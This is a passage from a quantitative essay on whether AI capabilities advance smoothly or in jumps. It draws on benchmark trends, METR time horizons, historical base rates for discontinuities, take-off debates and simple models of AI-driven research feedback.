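*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes later research by Du and colleagues, who compared models by training loss instead of size. On some tasks, they found that an ability appeared only once the loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous scoring. However, they define an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. An ability that improved gradually as loss fell could also meet this definition, so meeting it doesn't show that the gain was sudden.

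Another kind of jump becomes visible when researchers train the same network several times from different random starting points. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, reports that the results can fall into two separate groups. For example, a laboratory might train ten networks at each of three sizes and find that one of the smallest, five of the middle-sized and nine of the largest learn to add. The average score rises smoothly from 10% to 50% to 90%, although each network gets either all of its sums right or none. Averaging hides the jump, just as pooling data from different regions can hide jumps in the growth of states.

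*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) also notes that several studies question how widely the smooth result applies. The scoring explanation therefore accounts for some reported jumps, but probably not for those where continuous scores stay at chance level or where separate training runs either succeed or fail.

An ability that jumps with scale can still develop gradually over time. The computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI data. At that rate, an ability that takes a tenfold increase in computing power to develop will appear over about 17 months, with several models released along the way. It would look sudden only if a company made the whole increase in one step.

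### Three scores on ARC-AGI-3

The steepest recent rise came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games run by ARC Prize. According to its *Leaderboard*, the games challenge AI systems to adapt to unfamiliar interactive environments. ARC Prize recorded a best score of 0.50% for the test's release in March 2026 and 30.16% on 24 July. On 3 September, it reported a score of 62.7% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

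Percentages have a floor and a ceiling, which can distort the pace of change. Log-odds have neither. For a score p, they are

ln(p/(1 − p))

Raising a success rate from 0.5% to 1% adds about as much to the log-odds as raising it from 50% to 67%, because both changes roughly double the odds.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | −5.3 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | −0.8 |
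| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 |

If the first score dates from late March, the rate of improvement more than tripled from the first interval to the second, from about 0.25 to 0.8 percentage points a day. In log-odds, the gains were 4.5 and 1.4, or about 0.037 and 0.033 a day, so the rate hardly changed.

Three scores from different models can't establish a trend on either scale. The first log-odds value is especially sensitive to small changes in the score: 0.1% instead of 0.5% would have made the first step 1.6 larger. The July and September models came from different companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, so the second step doesn't measure a single developer's progress.

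Scores also depend on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what information it can retain. The 62.7% came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two changes to the harness for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other let it compress a long history.

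Tripling a score adds at least 1.1 to its log-odds, which is most of the step between July and September. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which ARC Prize built to use features OpenAI had designed. In log-odds, the difference between the model's two scores is larger than the whole rise from March to September. Looking for jumps in these scores therefore requires keeping the harness the same.

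### An index of many benchmarks

A single benchmark is most informative while models get some of its problems right and others wrong. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks to cover a longer period. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale. The expected score is

1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

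where θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. Models that have taken several benchmarks allow researchers to compare the difficulty of each, so two models can have comparable scores even if they never took the same test. The units of the resulting Epoch Capabilities Index are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

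The formula has the same S-shape as the one for chess results, so steady progress in ability produces a rapid rise in scores on each benchmark in turn. If a is 0.35, a benchmark score goes from 10% to 90% while ability rises by 12.5 points, which takes about eleven months at 14 points a year. The score would barely change before or after that period.

FrontierMath's hardest tier is a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on it and that Claude Fable 5 reached 88% within months. Epoch had revised the problems, so the two scores may not come from exactly the same set. The two models were 12.5 points apart on Epoch's index, but Fable 5 raised the index record by less than one point because OpenAI's models had already made most of the gain.

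### The change in slope in 2024

The index rose faster after April 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* used 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a new record. It compared one straight line through the records with two joined lines, which fit best when the join was at 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. Two standard criteria that penalize extra parameters favored the joined lines by about 13 to 1 and 6 to 1.

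The size and date of the increase are uncertain. When Epoch repeated the analysis on random resamples of its data, the 90% range was 1.3 to 3.1 times for the size and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Epoch did not compare the two lines with a smooth exponential, so this analysis can't show whether there was a break at all.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) made a broader comparison. It fitted eight curves, including a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola, to each of four measures, and judged each curve by how well it predicted later results, mainly those in the following six months. Three of the measures had accelerated. Across those three, two separate lines described the results best, one for *reasoning models*, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and one for other models. The reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance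 and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine an exact growth rate.

The speed-up around April 2024 that Baciak and colleagues cited may have begun several months later. That would fit this explanation, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. The earlier analysis forced its two lines to meet, which moves the join backward if there was really a jump. With slopes of 8.3 and 15.5, a jump of about 3 points in September would make the lines meet in April, so the two analyses are compatible.

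The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change. But the three measures that sped up draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically. Developers can train models on such problems by rewarding correct answers, so progress may have accelerated less in fields where answers are harder to check.

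### How early were the first reasoning models?

o1-preview's advance was modest by the measure AI Impacts used for older technologies, which is how many years an advance is ahead of the past trend. The model scored 135.8 in Epoch AI's 2026 data, 5.8 points above the record Claude 3.5 Sonnet had set twelve weeks earlier.

| Past rate | How it was calculated | Years early |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3 points a year | line fitted to records since December 2021 | 0.5 |
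| 3.0 points a year | from GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.7 |

The lower rate follows AI Impacts' usual practice of using the first and last points of a stretch. It covers a slow period after GPT-4, while the fitted line also includes the earlier, faster progress. The score is also uncertain. Epoch gives an interval of 132.2 to 139.3, so o1-preview might have been almost exactly on trend at the higher past rate or 2.9 years early at the lower one.

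By December 2024, OpenAI's o1 had reached 142.7, between 1.0 and 3.7 years ahead of the trend up to June. That lead came from two releases, so it doesn't count as a single discontinuity.

None of these results is close to ten years. At the lower past rate, a ten-year discontinuity in September 2024 would have required a score of about 161, which no model in Epoch AI's table reached until April 2026. At the higher rate, it would have required about 215. A ten-year threshold can distinguish the nuclear bomb from ordinary improvements in explosives, but almost any jump that could occur in modern AI would fall below it.

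Comparing a jump with the usual gain from a new record is more useful here. In the same table, o1-mini beat the previous record by 6.6 points and o1 added another 6.0. The median gain of the next eleven records was 2.0 points, so the first two reasoning models to set records each gained about three times the usual amount. The index then rose steadily at about 14 points a year. This fits a change in growth rate that began with a small discontinuity.

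### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by task length. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. They call this the model's *time horizon*. GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds in 2019, and GPT-4 had one of about five minutes in 2023.

Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, but the rate depends on which years are included. In January 2026 METR published these doubling times:

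| Models released from | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Extending these trends for two years gives horizons that differ by a factor of more than 20. The shorter windows capture any recent acceleration, but they contain fewer models, so one unusually good release has more influence. Globaia's chart, with data to April 2026, gives a doubling time of 129 days from 2023 onward, almost the same as in January.

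Individual estimates are also very uncertain. Epoch's 2025 compilation of METR's data puts Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4.8 hours, with an interval from 1.8 to 20.4 hours. The top of that interval is three and a half doublings above the bottom, or about 15 months of progress at 129 days per doubling.

The best models have since reached the limit of what the tasks can measure. The latest horizon on Globaia's chart is about 17 hours, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. To estimate the task length at which a model starts to fail half the time, researchers need enough tasks that are too hard for it. Without them, a few successes or failures can move the estimate by many hours. Researchers could therefore miss a real jump or mistake a lucky result on a few long tasks for one.

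The weakness of a ten-year threshold is also especially clear for the time horizon. If the horizon doubles every 129 days, it doubles about 28 times in ten years. If the previous record were one hour, a model would need a horizon of more than 300 million hours to count as ten years early.

### Anthropic's models since October 2025

The newest evidence of a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with access to results for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main measurement, which is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The growth rate rose from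 about 15 points a year to about 29.

The result depends on which models are included. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone could fit a single step up at Claude Mythos with the rate otherwise unchanged. The additional internal models don't fit that description. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other analysis choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

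One reason for the lower figure could be that Anthropic was catching up. In Epoch AI's table, Claude Opus 4.5 was 3 points behind the record in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5 held the record in June 2026. Between those months, Anthropic's best public score rose about 23 points a year, while the overall record rose about 17. METR also offers the opposite explanation, that other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks. In that case, including those models would hide some of the real acceleration.

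Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two further cautions from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't fully check the assessment because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Scores from November are hard to compare with earlier ones. Epoch recalculates every score on its index when it adds models and benchmarks. Globaia reports a record Epoch index score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but it lists GPT-4 at 122, compared with 126 in Epoch's earlier tables. Some of the apparent gain since the summer may come from recalculation. Claude Fable 5.2 also leads a rival index from Artificial Analysis with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.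 That index recently changed too, and its new version covers only the latest models, so it can't show a long trend.

### Use by American firms

Businesses have adopted AI much more slowly than its scores have risen. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. Both percentages come from answers to the same Census Bureau question. The increase is a gain of 0.25 in log-odds. If adoption continued at this pace along a logistic curve, half of firms would use AI after about another three years and four months.

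Globaia describes a similar gap for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks. On four tests of practical work, the best scores rose from 1–20% in 2024 to 66–93%. Yet Stanford researchers found that in most business functions, fewer than 10% of organisations were using agents. In these figures, test scores have risen abruptly and use has grown gradually, whereas in Levinthal's history of wireless, gradual engineering led to abrupt changes in markets.

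But the share of firms using AI is a narrow measure of use, because a company that tries a chatbot once a week counts the same as one that runs thousands of agents. Spending has grown much faster. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was on pace to grow 8-fold in a year.

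Even this acceleration doesn't require any company's growth rate to rise. Todd estimates that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If one company starts with 90% of the two companies' revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while the other starts with 10% and grows tenfold, their combined revenue will grow 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. Growth accelerates in the same way in Hanson's model of world output, as a faster-growing part of the economy becomes a larger share of the total.

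## Forecasting a jump in AI from past discontinuities

Forecasters can use the frequency of jumps in other technologies as a starting point for estimating the chance of one in AI. AI Impacts found about one large, robust discontinuity per trend per thousand years, but it had picked trends that seemed likely to contain them. Nuño Sempere sought a less biased estimate using 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors probably weren't thinking about discontinuities.

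### From past jumps to a probability

Sempere read briefly about each technology and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He judged the discontinuity to be big in 12 of the technologies, or 24%. He guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which makes four, or roughly 10% of all the technologies. To estimate the yearly chance of a big discontinuity, he counted from 1750, or from a technology's start if that was later. Technologies that had a big discontinuity took an average of 88 years to reach their first, which implies a chance of about 1% a year.

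For AI he raised the figures to a 30% chance of ever having a large, robust discontinuity and 2% a year if it does. He said that he based this on his forecasting experience and had not derived it in a principled way. The estimates imply very different chances for a single decade:

| Starting point | Chance of a large, robust jump within ten years |
|---|---|
| AI Impacts' average trend | 1% |
| Sempere's typical technology (10%, then 1% a year) | 1% |
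| Sempere's adjusted figure for AI (30%, then 2% a year) | 5% |
| A technology certain to jump eventually, at 1% a year | 10% |

The 1% comes from history, and the rest comes from Sempere's opinion of AI. One of his reasons was that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, might have been a discontinuity. Critics replied that GPT-3 had followed a known relationship between the resources put into a model and how well it predicts text.

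Another critic objected that someone with enough hindsight and archival material can make any advance look continuous, so the classification means little to people who have to react to events. Sempere answered that he had not searched for such explanations, and that if he had, 24% would be a lower bound. He also acknowledged that his interest in discontinuities might have made him see too many. A member of the AI Impacts team noted that its own investigation had covered eight of his technologies and confirmed discontinuities in three, but this overlap is too small to test his judgement.

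The choice of measure matters more than any of these corrections. If AI had 100 independent measures, each with a 0.1% chance of a jump per year, the chance of at least one jump in a decade would be 63%. AI's measures are not independent, but forecasters still have to specify both a measure and a period. Even if a field has a 24% chance of a big jump in a century, the chance of one during the five years when AI reaches human level is only about 1%, unless something about that stage makes jumps more likely.

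Measuring jumps in years of progress is also a problem. Even a ten-year jump is almost impossible on many AI benchmarks, so a low chance of a 100-year jump is weak evidence about whether AI could improve enough in one month to surprise everyone.

Knowing how a technology works can improve on a base rate, but it can also mislead. Engineers who understood ballistics could have foreseen the jump that came with intercontinental missiles. But according to Grace, physicists thought the leading theory of 1957 ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin, and a material discovered thirty years later superconducted at more than 90. A forecaster who trusted that theory would have been wrong, and more confident than one who used only the base rate.

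### Extrapolation with error bands

Most technology forecasts extend a trend. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested how far such forecasts can be trusted, using cost data for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each of many past dates, they used the previous few years of data to forecast later costs, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

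Their model is a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock. Shocks accumulate, so a technology that has one bad year continues from its new position and does not return to the old trend line. If a forecaster estimates μ from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the average squared error grows in proportion to

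τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated trend. With five past changes, the typical forecast error is about three times as large at five years as at one year, and about nine times as large at twenty. With sixteen past changes, the error at twenty years is only about six and a half times the error at one year.

The real errors grew at about this rate, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as the simplest version of the model predicted. Farmer and Lafond explained the difference by allowing shocks in neighbouring years to be correlated. Errors shrank when the forecasts used more past data, as expected if trends are fairly stable.

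The resulting forecast ranges are wide. For solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, their formula gives a central forecast of about 15 cents for 2030, with a 95% range from about 2 cents to $1.20. They estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

Technologies that improve faster are less predictable. Under the fitted relationship between speed and volatility, a technology whose cost halves every year has yearly shocks of about 0.55 on the logarithmic scale. A forecaster with five years of data would expect a 32-fold improvement over the next five, but the range within one standard deviation is about 6-fold to 180-fold. The relationship is loose, since hard drives improved almost this fast and were steadier. Still, if AI is like these technologies, a very large surprise could be within the normal error of a trend forecast.

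Farmer and Lafond treated any sudden breaks in their data as errors rather than modeling them, and concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible. They also looked for signs that the shocks had a heavy-tailed distribution and found little.

This is a good test of the method for ordinary surprises in technologies that keep improving, but weak evidence about the largest jumps, such as the nuclear bomb. The 53 series add up to about 1,000 years of data, so at AI Impacts' average rate the whole collection should contain about one century-sized jump. Many of the series track chemicals and cover fewer than twenty years. Farmer and Lafond had also dropped 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement over their full history, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to drop.

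Forecasting technological progress from production instead of time does not improve accuracy much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on how much of a product manufacturers had made. In the vast majority of cases, the two forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

### The dispute over take-off

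"Take-off" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, extended the argument and debated it in 2008 with Robin Hanson, who describes long-run economic history in terms of growth modes.

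Yudkowsky expects a sudden jump in AI capability. Human brains are a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and similar in design, yet only humans build cities and rockets. He infers that a modest improvement in an AI's design could make it vastly more capable, and that the AI could then use its new abilities to improve itself further. In that case, past trends in AI would give little warning.

Hanson thinks that ability consists of many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which different teams develop and trade. A single project would then have difficulty pulling far ahead of the rest of the world, because most of what it needs comes from others. He still expects growth to speed up, and thinks a new growth mode could be much faster than the industrial one, but with the gains spread across the economy.

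Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argued in 2018 that growth would be fast but continuous. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already valuable enough to change the economy. He thinks the chimpanzee comparison is misleading because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, whereas companies are trying hard to make AI useful and so should find most of the easy gains along the way. AI Impacts' data weakly support his view, since jumps were rarer in measures close to a product's purpose. But his argument would not apply if companies had been improving the wrong thing.

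Christiano expects world output to double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% at present. His prediction would fail if output grew by 3% a year until it suddenly doubled within a single year.

Even growth that passed the test would leave very little time to respond. Suppose output follows a hyperbola like Kremer's, doubling in four years, then in two, then in one. The one-year doubling would start only two years after the four-year doubling ended, and output would grow eightfold in seven years without a discontinuity. For a government that takes three years to pass a law, Christiano's path might differ little from Yudkowsky's.

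Output may also be the wrong measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow abilities that help with AI research from broad ones that raise output. AI could speed up its own development long before the rest of the economy shows much effect, and the test would then detect the change late.

### When software does the research

Much of this disagreement comes down to how strongly progress in AI speeds up further progress. A simple model makes the issue precise. Let S be the quality of AI software, meaning how much work it can do on a fixed set of computers, and let Q be all the research done so far. Suppose that every doubling of Q produces r doublings of S:

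S = Q^r

If the software does all the research, new research arrives at a rate proportional to S, so

dQ/dt = Q^r

in suitable units. To double S, Q has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and the time this takes is proportional to Q^(1−r). Each doubling of software therefore takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
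|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 2.2 years |

When r is below 1, new ideas become harder to find faster than the software improves, so progress slows even without human bottlenecks. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the equation reaches infinity in finite time, after about four and a half years for r = 1.2. No real system would follow it that far. But the time needed for ten doublings differs by less than two years between r = 1.0 and r = 1.2, so crossing the threshold need not look sudden.

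Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue from past research on AI algorithms that the feedback from AI improving AI software could overcome diminishing returns, even without additional chips. Training a new system takes months, and testing ideas often requires expensive experiments, but they think researchers could find ways around both obstacles.

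The initial speed of the process matters as well as r. If better software has supplied half of recent AI progress and r is exactly 1, software has to start improving six times as fast as before to deliver three years of progress in one. In related work in 2025, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that such a feedback loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years. One critic warned that readers would mistake the formal presentation of these estimates for evidence that the numbers are well constrained.

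### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the feedback could already sustain an acceleration by itself, with the number of researchers and computers held fixed. Their condition is

(return to research) × (effect of ability on research) × (effect of software on ability) > 1

The return to research plays the same role as r. They set it at 1 because the efficiency of AI algorithms and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate the last term at 6.5, so a 1% gain in software efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index. The condition then holds if each index point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

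To compare this with experience, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point ((ln 4)/16), which is below the threshold. The product in the condition is then about 0.56. At that value, if the numbers of people and computers stopped increasing, each doubling of software efficiency would take about 36% longer than the last.

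Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold productivity gain is very likely an overestimate. A doubling would give only 4% per point. But they also cite an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting all kinds of improvement. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the return to research rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which 9% would exceed. The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and they think the effect of each point is increasing. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

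Progress can accelerate even if the condition is not met. AI companies keep adding staff and chips, and AI can speed up their research without being able to sustain the acceleration alone. The recent speed-up in the progress of Anthropic's models could therefore have occurred even if the feedback is still too weak to meet the condition.

### Computing power, experiments and growth spurts

AI progress depends on computing power as well as software. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. If a thousand automated researchers have to share the same computers for their tests, most will be waiting. Attempts to measure how far additional researchers can make up for scarce computing power have been inconclusive.

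Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to show their value. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which ability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. If A and T are both 10, ability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves ability at 100 unless T rises too.

A feedback loop can also be strong for a while and then weaken. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million, which makes training 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that process became free, training would be only twice as efficient as it was at the start. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. On a chart, it would look like the start of an explosion until the unimproved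 process made up most of the cost.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, suggest why the first gains could come easily. They compare an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, and note that several researchers describe current agents as taking only the low-hanging fruit. Early gains are weak evidence of later progress unless each new model can make improvements that the previous one couldn't.

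More capable AI could loosen some of these limits by earning revenue that pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect this larger loop to be slower. They also report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local resistance, and such opposition could slow the loop further.

### How forecasts of AI have turned out

In a large 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on earlier questions) predicted AI performance on three benchmarks and when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median superforecaster expected the gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across the four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability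 of about 10%, and experts about 25%.

These forecasters mostly underestimated a trend. A year before the mathematics result, a Google DeepMind system had come within one point of gold. The benchmark scores also rose over several years, through a succession of models. Someone who updated a forecast every few months would have anticipated most of the improvement, but someone who had to forecast once, in 2022, would have had to predict much faster progress.

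*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, erred in the other direction. It describes AI taking over AI research and becoming far more capable than people by the end of 2027. When its authors graded their predictions for 2025, they found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had forecast, while many of their qualitative predictions were roughly on schedule. If progress stayed at 65% of the forecast pace, the events it places at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. But the scenario assumes that progress accelerates, so the 2025 results test its forecast of the starting speed and barely test its claim that AI will later speed up AI research.

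Both groups got the rate wrong, in opposite directions, and neither record includes a clear case of forecasters missing a discontinuity. Expert forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power also got a trend wrong. Farmer and Lafond note that they were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

A more direct forecast of acceleration has not yet been resolved. In August 2025, the median expert in a pilot study gave a 20% chance that effective computing power, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8%. The estimated recent speed-up in Anthropic's models does not settle the question, because it covers only one company and uses a different measure.
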